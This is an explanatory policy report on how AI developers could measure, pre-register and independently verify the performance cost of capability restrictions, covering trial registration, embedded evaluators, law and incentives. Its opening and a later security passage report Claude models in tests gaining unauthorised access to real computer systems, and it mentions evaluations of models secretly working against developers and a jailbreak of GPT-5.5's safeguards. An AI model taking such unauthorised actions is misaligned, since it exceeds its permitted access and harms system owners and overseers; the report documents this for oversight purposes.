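The best reason not to release an unrestricted model is that people could misuse it. Such models can also cause harm during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, intentionally run without cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company had misconfigured the test environment, leaving the models connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was intentionally given internet access and took unauthorised actions online.

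These incidents are a reason to be careful about who runs an unrestricted model, but they don't justify keeping its scores on ordinary work secret, because those scores can't be used to attack a computer. Anthropic already publishes many scores for Mythos 5, a model the general public can't use.

A developer may also want to protect trade secrets, such as the exact contents of its training data. It can do this and still state, for example, that two models were trained with the same data and computing, except that a filter removed 8% of the documents from one model's data. *Deep Ignorance* withholds the removed documents because of their subject, but describes the filter and reports the share it removed.

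When a developer reports no comparison model, the price of a second training run is a better explanation than concealment, because the developer may never have trained one. Each full run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, which are advanced AI chips. If renting one chip costs $2.50 an hour, a run costs about $50,000, which a research group may be able to raise. A commercial model can cost more than $100 million to train, and few companies would spend that much again to measure how much a filter reduced the model's capabilities.

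The second run can be much cheaper if the restriction begins late in training. Tice and colleagues added good examples to some versions only in roughly the last tenth of training, so these versions could share all earlier training with the unfiltered model. If a $100 million model had its restriction added at the same stage, and the cost were spread evenly, the comparison model would need about $9 million of extra training. For a filter that applies from the start, a developer could train a small matched pair and publish the loss and the models' size. The result would be a rough guide, since the effect may differ in a larger model.

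A developer that has no comparison model can also say so. Anthropic could state whether it ever trained a version of Opus 5 on cyber tasks. If it did train one, it could publish both versions' scores on ordinary programming without giving anyone access to the more dangerous version.

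## Would pre-registered tests make the figures trustworthy?

Even a developer with a good comparison model could run many benchmarks on both versions and publish only the results it liked. Pre-registration makes this much harder to hide, because the developer writes down what it will test and how it will calculate the loss, then files the dated plan with an outside party before anyone sees a result. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe two websites, OSF and AsPredicted, that time-stamp such plans. Researchers can publish a plan there immediately or keep it private until they are ready.

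### What a plan can and cannot prevent

In the earlier example with 20 benchmarks, the developer could make a loss look like a gain by publishing only the five luckiest results. If it had to name five benchmarks in advance, chance would be as likely to make the loss look too large as too small.

A pre-registered plan also commits researchers to a question before they see the results. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier study of how far posts spread on social media. With the same data and the same kind of model, researchers could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least 10 reposts, but could explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. The first task is easy because few posts get 10 reposts. Without a plan, someone who had seen both results might publish only the first.

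Pre-registration doesn't stop a developer from inventing data, and the plan itself can be biased. A developer can guess without any testing that a classifier will flag a smaller share of requests than of sessions, or that a filter on virology texts will hardly affect performance in school mathematics. It could register the measure that gives the more flattering result and then follow its plan. Knowing the test in advance can also make cheating easier. Volkswagen's engineers could write software to recognise the emissions test because the test followed a fixed procedure.

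A time stamp also doesn't prove that the developer hadn't already run the test in private. If the registration website keeps plans private, a developer could register several and later reveal only the one that gave the result it liked best.

### The record in medicine

Medical researchers have been registering trials for long enough to give some idea of what registration does. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and blood vessel disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. All the later teams had registered their trials on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, and none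 of the earlier ones had.

Registration requires researchers to name their main outcome in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most successful one afterwards. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If those 12 didn't include the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome, researchers could have claimed success in 14 of the 25 (56%) by choosing the main outcome at the end, almost the same share as before 2000.

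Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. They had few trials to compare, and much else changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. It may have favoured questions whose answers were truly uncertain. A shortage of promising new drugs is a less likely cause, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that other researchers had already studied. The later trials didn't use tougher comparisons either, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with about 60% of the earlier ones.

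Registration timing is another reason for caution. According to the paper's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Many of these teams must have registered after their trials began, so the registered outcome was not always the original one. They may still have registered before seeing any results.

Registration also doesn't guarantee that researchers follow their plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 with its plan. They counted openly declared changes as correct, since there can be good reasons for a change. Even so, 58 of the 67 papers departed from their plans. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without declaring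 them.

Other reviews looked only at main outcomes. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which the median share of trials with a changed main outcome was 31%. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* reports a higher share, with changes in 104 of 212 trials (49%). The researchers justified the change in only 16 of those 104.

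Commercial funding doesn't necessarily make outcome switching more common. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) found it in 39 of 216 cancer drug trials. The odds were about a fifth as high with for-profit funding as with non-profit funding. Drug companies may be more careful because regulators check their trials closely. AI developers don't face that scrutiny when they measure the cost of restrictions.

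These studies show that registration helps mainly by making changes visible. Goldacre and colleagues could count the switched outcomes only because the trial researchers had recorded their plans. But someone has to check each trial's report against its plan, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial, and someone has to act on the results. The team sent 58 letters of correction, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

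### Plans and reporting standards for AI

Hofman and colleagues adapted pre-registration to machine learning with a two-part form. Researchers complete the first part, on the question and the measure of success, before they train a model, and the second, on the finished model, before they test it. Six doctoral students tried the form while using a survey of American teenagers to predict depression. All but one saw clear value in it. But when interviewers asked what they would do after a disappointing final test, three described steps that involved going back to the test data. Unless they reported this, their next score would look better than it should. The students had no product to sell, so a developer's staff could easily make the same mistake without meaning to mislead anyone.

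*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 28-item standard for how developers report benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this publicly or with a credible third party. They should also give the exact model version, the safeguards in force and the number of runs, and say whether they repeated the test under other conditions, such as with weaker safeguards. If a developer also reported how the model performed on harmless tasks under different safeguards, it would be publishing a restriction cost.

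In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate STREAM. None of the developers said concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions, although Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers register an indicative, non-binding set of warning results. This makes sense for a judgement about danger, which draws on many kinds of evidence. A restriction cost is a difference between two scores, so there is less reason not to fix the calculation in advance.

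Other groups have also issued guidance. According to McCaslin and colleagues, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) includes registering the analysis. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a protocol for registering and reporting AI tests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports that its AI centre has released draft practices for automated benchmarks for public comment. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance to outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent testers, published the AEF-1 standard in late 2025, which deals mainly with evaluators' independence, access and openness.

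Few people seem to pre-register AI tests. A page on Manifund, a site for funding research projects, reports that a project called Evaluation Cards looked for pre-registration details on 635 benchmarks and found none. The page's author is developing a tool for locking test plans, and so has an interest in pointing out the gap. An empty entry could mean that a plan exists but nobody recorded it.

Some academics have nevertheless pre-registered a test. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, the configurations and the rules for excluding answers, then waited for new models. Their main result came from the first eligible one, Grok 4.20, and they repeated the test on five later releases. The researchers couldn't have tried the test on these models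 before registering it, because the models weren't yet available.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring programs before any data were collected. It published a new version for each change and flagged the change in the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI studies, registered its methods on OSF and listed its departures from the plan. The registration's time stamp predates the posting of the paper, which is weaker evidence than one that predates the data.

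No developer or outside tester appears to have publicly registered a measurement of what a capability restriction costs. Some may have done so privately.

### A plan for testing a memory limit

Suppose a developer erases a model's memory between sessions and wants to claim that this lowers performance by no more than 1 point. A convincing test would start with the developer recording exactly which two systems it will compare.

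The developer can identify the two systems with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. A memory limit doesn't change the trained model, so the model file should have the same hash in both systems. The developer also hashes the files that control memory, safety classifiers and standing instructions, and only the hash for the memory settings should differ. If the restriction were a filter on the training data, the model files would differ, and the plan would have to explain how the developer trained the comparison model.

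Outsiders who use a model over the internet can't calculate these hashes. In the physics study, the researchers' program checked the model name returned with every answer and stopped if the name was wrong, but the company supplies that name. Someone with access to the developer's servers has to confirm that the hashed files are the ones in use.

Next the developer chooses the tasks and decides how much each kind counts. Some tasks must be projects that last several sessions, so that the test can detect the effect of a memory limit. The developer could base the weights on three months of customer logs. Suppose 80% of the logged work fits into one session, 15% runs over several sessions with full notes supplied each time, and 5% runs over several sessions without notes.

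The plan also has to specify the unit, here the percentage of tasks completed correctly, and the form of the answers. The form can determine whether a test detects any difference. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. When they had to choose every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

Refusals count as failures in the main result, and the developer publishes a second result without the refused tasks. A model without memory may also ask the user what happened in an earlier session. In this test, an automated user answers from a script. The developer reports the number of extra questions separately, because they take up a customer's time but don't lower the score if the model then succeeds.

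The developer sets the equivalence margin at 1 point and fixes the number of runs, so that it can't keep testing until it gets a result it likes. It then files the plan with an outsider, who publishes the filing date, the hash of the plan and the date the results are due. This would make it easier to interpret a developer's failure to publish results, because customers would have good reason to ask why it had missed a public deadline.

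Finally, the developer runs both systems on the same tasks and reports every run, including those that crashed or that it stopped early. The table shows a hypothetical result.

| Kind of task | Weight | Score with memory | Score without memory | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 80% | 70.0 | 69.9 | 0.1 |
| Several sessions, with notes | 15% | 62.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 |
| Several sessions, without notes | 5% | 55.0 | 31.0 | 24.0 |
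| Weighted average | 100% | 68.1 | 66.5 | 1.6 |

If the 95% confidence interval extends half a point on either side, the true loss is between about 1.1 and 2.1 points. The whole interval is above the margin, so the developer has to report a meaningful loss.

Without a plan, the developer could have dropped the last group as unrepresentative. The average loss on the remaining tasks would be (0.80 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 2.0) / 0.95 = 0.4 points. With the same margin of error, the interval would run from a gain of 0.1 to a loss of 0.9, so the developer could claim no meaningful loss. To argue against a law requiring memory limits, it could instead publish only the 24-point loss. The registered plan would expose both choices.

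### Choosing the margin

Medical researchers use a similar margin in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials and found that 15 of the 17 with this design succeeded. Researchers may choose the design when they already expect the treatments to be about equally good, but a generous margin also makes success easier. The memory limit in the example would pass with a margin of 3 points.

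Developers therefore need to justify the margin before the test. They could ask customers how large a loss would make them consider another product. They could also look at their own advertising, since a developer that presents a 1-point gain as progress has little basis for dismissing a 1-point loss.

The plan should set a margin for each group, perhaps 5 points, as well as one for the average, because a loss of 20 points on 5% of the work would lower the average by only 1 point. A developer could then report that a restriction causes no meaningful loss overall but a serious one for customers with long projects.

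The same rule should apply to developers that want to report a large loss, who could claim a meaningful one only if the whole interval lies above the margin. If the interval includes the margin, for example from 0.6 to 1.6 points, the result is inconclusive, and neither a developer selling the product nor one opposing a law could cite it as support.

### Deadlines, leaks and private trials

Developers may object that they release models too quickly to pre-register tests. McCaslin and colleagues mention past releases in which staff had only days or even hours to consider safety results, and the COVID-19 trials suggest that people in a hurry don't keep to their plans. But a developer can write most of the plan before the model exists and reuse it for each release. If the test isn't finished by launch day, the developer can say that it hasn't measured the cost yet and give the date when it will.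 It shouldn't put a provisional figure in the launch post, because many customers will never see the correction.

Publishing the whole plan could also spoil the test, because developers might train their models on the questions. The developer could instead publish the weights, unit, margin and one sample question, and leave the full set with the outsider. Publishing a hash of the full set would reveal any later change to the questions. The questions still reach the developer's servers during the test, so the next round needs new ones. Leaks are less of a problem for a memory limit than for a training filter, because the systems with and without the limit use the same trained model, so any leaked answers are available to both. But if both can complete a project from memorised answers, the test may miss the harm from losing memory of earlier sessions.

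Safeguards also change after launch, as Claude Fable 5's did in July, and a full test after every small change would be expensive. The plan could require a quick check on a fixed set of tasks after each change, and a full test if more than an agreed share of the results differ. Each published figure should include its date and the hashes of the systems tested, so that the outsider can confirm whether it still applies to the product on sale.

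Private trials are harder to deal with. A developer could run the whole test in secret and register it only if the result was good. Doing so would help the developer less if the official test used new questions, because luck in the private trial wouldn't carry over. In the example with 20 benchmarks, the five luckiest benchmarks would on average show the true loss of 2 points on new questions.

A developer could use a private trial to find which kinds of task the restriction affects least, then build its plan around them. Waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet, as the researchers did with Grok 4.20, works well for outsiders, but a developer can try a memory limit on last year's model and learn roughly where the new one will score lower.

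Banning such trials would be a mistake, because testers need them to find broken tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified. The developer should instead disclose each trial and its result when it files the plan. The outsider should then check the weights against the customer logs and draw the final questions from a larger pool that the developer hasn't seen.

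## Who could check the figures, and what would reward accurate ones?

The plan for testing a memory limit depends on an outsider who can examine the customer logs and both versions of the model. She needs the logs to count how often the limit blocks customers' requests, and the models to measure the loss on each kind of task and judge how good the missing answers would have been.

### Outsiders with access to unrestricted models

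The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models with their safeguards switched off to find out how dangerous they are. It could use similar access to measure how much a restriction reduces a model's usefulness, by giving the restricted and unrestricted versions a large set of harmless programming or biology tasks and comparing the scores.

METR, an American nonprofit that assesses advanced AI, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its list of publications up to 5 November 2026 covers capabilities, risks and weaknesses in safeguards, but no title mentions the cost of a safeguard. That fits its purpose of helping the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI. Evaluators who have only a few days or weeks with a model also have good reason to look for dangers first.

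Even a government tester may not see the product that customers get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Any cost measured on the earlier version would also have been out of date if the fix made the safeguards stricter.

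### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The two companies have since agreed to very different terms.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the conditions. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

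| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, model architecture or legally privileged files | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Narrow | Only with Anthropic's approval |
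| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer's intentions | Six people for four months, with selected models and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased | Control of its own text, subject to redactions; nothing about internal-only models |

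METR also plans two assessments at OpenAI, one of misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and one of its monitoring. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments covers restriction costs, and two of their conditions would hinder one that did. METR could not use Anthropic's raw logs to check a claim such as the "under 5% of sessions" figure for Claude Fable 5, because customer data is off limits. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. When a model's training data is filtered, the unrestricted version used for comparison would usually be internal-only, so an evaluator under those terms could measure the loss but not report it.

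Critics of OpenAI's programme complain mostly about its narrow scope. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, notes in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR's assignment is smaller than METR had proposed. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

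The programmes are too new to judge by their results. Transluce's six weeks start in early December, so its report can't appear before mid-January 2027. Transluce hopes to do a fuller assessment after that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise.

### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that relies on a developer's money may hesitate to publish an unwelcome figure. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing from them. Transluce is also working without payment. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture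 already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but publishing an unwelcome figure could still harm their partnership.

Evaluators who charge nothing still depend on the developer for access. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of that exercise, including the option for companies to withdraw silently. But METR (2026) publicly concluded in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year, so at least one harsh review did not end the relationship.

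### What a reviewer found in a private report

METR has already checked a different Anthropic estimate, of how much AI speeds up the company's research. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

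The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, so the figure wasn't false, but it left out the uncertainty. Only someone who had read both versions could know that. Anthropic may have wanted to sound reassuring, or an editor may have shortened a complicated passage. But the threshold mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

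METR's separate estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving shows how much work such a check can take. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

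It should be easier to check how much a restriction lowers a model's performance than how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress. A tester can run the same tasks with a classifier on and off, but nobody can run a second Anthropic without AI to see how fast it would have progressed.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit who handles an unrestricted model. For example, Anthropic found that Claude models broke into real computer systems in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). Hackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. It restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names (METR, 2026).

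These risks are a reason to test on the developer's own machines, where the embedded evaluators mostly work anyway. Checking the figures also requires only harmless tasks, most of which can run offline.

Trade secrets are a harder problem for anyone checking the figures. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's assessment by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is much weaker for performance lost to capability restrictions, because a developer can report that loss without revealing its training methods.

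A developer could reasonably keep its exact revenue losses private. If it revealed that a third of its pharmaceutical customers had left over a safeguard, rivals would know which customers to pursue. It could give the exact figure to the evaluator and publish a range. It could also reasonably withhold the list of harmless requests that trigger a classifier, because attackers could use it to map the classifier's limits.

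Evaluators can check usage figures without reading anyone's conversations. The evaluator writes a query that counts sessions with a fallback, and the developer's staff run it and return only the totals. To test the count, she could open ordinary accounts beforehand, run 1,000 sessions, and see 50 of them fall back. If the query finds only 40 in those accounts, the count is wrong. The developer must not know which accounts are hers, or it could count only those correctly.

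### What the law covers

Few legal duties specifically cover the cost of a capability restriction, so most apply to a false cost figure only if it also misleads someone about risk, a product or an investment.

| Duty | What it covers | Does it reach restriction costs? | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the developer's safety framework | Only indirectly | Up to $1 million per violation |
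| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incidents, much as in SB 53 | Only indirectly | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Information the European Commission requests to check compliance | Yes, if the Commission needs the figure for that purpose | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls and independent assessment | No | None, since it is voluntary |
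| US law on deceptive advertising | Misleading claims that matter to customers | Yes, for claims made in selling a product | Usually an order to stop, then fines for disobeying it |
| US securities law | False or missing facts that matter to investors | Yes, if the cost is large enough | Damages to investors |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish any general restrictions on a new model's use before releasing it, but not how much those restrictions reduce the model's performance. If a developer said it had left out a safeguard against biological weapons because the model would have become useless, when its own tests showed a loss of 1 point, that might count as a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A false figure for the effect of a memory limit probably wouldn't count as one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and European rules,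 is accordingly about assessing and reducing risks. California's November suit against OpenAI also seems to concern safety, since the attorney general described 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider of a general-purpose model complies. Article 92 lets it test the model, appoint independent experts and ask for access to source code. If a developer argued that a stronger safeguard would ruin its product, the Commission could ask for the measurements and fine the developer for misleading answers. It is less clear whether "the model concerned" would include an unrestricted version that the developer never put on the market.

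The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on claims to customers under general advertising law, which requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. A developer would run a similar risk if it advertised that its safeguards had "no effect on performance" without having tested the model with and without them.

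A prospectus carries stricter liability. Investors who sue over a false statement in one don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But the misstated fact must be material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Accountants often start with a 5% rule of thumb, though American regulators warn against relying on it alone. Mowshowitz gives a figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and 5% of that is $840 million. A safeguard could therefore cost the company $500 million in a quarter and arguably not need to be disclosed separately.

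These laws deal better with low figures in advertisements than with high figures in arguments against a bill. US law punishes deliberate lies to federal agencies and congressional investigators, but it gives companies wide freedom to argue about legislation. When OpenAI's Jason Kwon warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California, he was making a political prediction, and no law in the table would have required him to support it with a measurement.

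### Scoring forecasts

Where the law does not ensure accurate figures, developers need another reason to report them. At launch, each developer could publish a forecast of a restriction's cost, and an outsider could compare it with the result six months later. If the developer pays a penalty that grows with the square of its error, its best choice is an unbiased forecast, as long as it has nothing else to gain from the forecast.

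Usually it does gain something. Suppose the penalty is k × (error)², and shading the forecast by d points brings the developer b × d in sales or lighter regulation. It does best by choosing

d = b / 2k.

If shading is worth $5 million a point and k is $10 million, the developer will deliberately misstate the figure by a quarter of a point. If k is $1 million, it will misstate the figure by 2.5 points. A public record of past errors works the same way, because customers and legislators penalize the company by trusting it less, but nobody knows how large that penalty is.

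Forecasts work for quantities that someone can later count, such as the share of requests blocked by mistake, but not for lost sales. The developer also controls part of the result. If it forecast a fallback rate of 5% and sees 7%, it can loosen the classifier until the rate falls to 5%, so the scorer has to check the safeguard's strength as well. If the scorer relies on the developer for the final count, the developer supplies both the forecast and the figure used to judge it.

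### Giving everyone the same figure

Legislators could refuse to consider any estimate that the company doesn't also publish on its product page, in the same unit. This would discourage exaggeration, since an inflated figure would put customers off, and would bring the estimate under advertising law. The rule would cost little and require no access to secret data except what the developer chose to rely on.

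It works badly if developers agree on what to report. When every company says that a safeguard lowers performance by 6 points, none of them looks worse than its rivals, and the threat of losing customers mostly disappears. A binding version, under which a regulator may require any restriction that the developer says has little effect on performance, rewards developers for reporting large losses, as the work on Kwerel's permit scheme showed.

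### Measuring the cost in stages

A developer could apply a new limit to a random half of its customers for a month before extending it to the rest. This would measure how many customers leave because of the limit, which benchmarks can't do. If each half has 20,000 customers and about 10% normally leave in a month, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 20,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 0.84 points in the share who leave.

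Staging works poorly for safeguards against serious harm, because attackers need only one unprotected account. It works better for limits on memory or task length. For dangerous capabilities, a developer can instead loosen the restriction for vetted users first, as Anthropic does for security professionals. But those users aren't a random sample, and they probably need the blocked capability more than most customers do.

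The developer also has an interest in the trial's outcome. If it doesn't want the limit extended, it can delay fixing the annoyances that drive people away. An outsider should assign the groups and receive the raw totals.

### Comparing developers

If four developers report losing about 1 point to similar classifiers and a fifth reports losing 6, the fifth will have to explain the difference. Economists call the regulatory version of this comparison yardstick competition, after a 1985 paper by Andrei Shleifer. The regulator judges each firm by what the others spend, so no firm can get better treatment by exaggerating its own costs. Differences between products limit this approach, since a company with many biologists among its customers will really lose more from a biology filter.

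Some comparisons don't need the developers' cooperation. The start-up Gray Swan tests models from many companies on 17 measures of risk, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the start-up pays for the public tests itself and controls the conclusions. Gray Swan could count wrongly refused requests in the same way. But it isn't fully independent, because it has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, one of the companies it rates.

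OpenAI has recently proposed a shared measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before it is trained to act as an assistant. The company published its own results even though, as its chief scientist acknowledged, competitors can use them to see where it stands. That weakens the claim that competition always prevents developers from revealing such data. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity leaves out everything after the first stage of training and isn't directly comparable between models that divide text differently. It might therefore reflect the effect of a data filter, but it can't reflect the effect of refusal training or a classifier.

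Comparing developers' figures is the method most vulnerable to collusion, because only a few companies make the most capable models and they could agree on what to report. But an agreed figure is hard to defend once a single outsider has measured the real one. Any one developer could also break the agreement by publishing its real figure, and a company that already has the safeguard and wants its rivals to have to adopt it would profit from doing so.

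### Staff who know the real figure

Employees who have seen the test results can expose a false figure without an evaluator's help, but they may be afraid to. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear would make employees less likely to report a misleading figure.

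SB 53 protects employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It would not protect a sales analyst who reports that the company doubled its estimate of lost revenue for a meeting with legislators, because she does not work on such incidents and the doubled estimate is neither a catastrophic danger nor a breach of the act. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be illegal. That law would protect the analyst if the false figure appeared in an advertisement or a prospectus, but perhaps not if the company used it only for lobbying.

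An OpenAI employee could take the figure to an embedded evaluator such as Apollo Research. Under its terms, though, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. To check a disputed figure independently, Apollo would have to run the test again, which requires the unrestricted model, or count the sessions, which requires the usage data.
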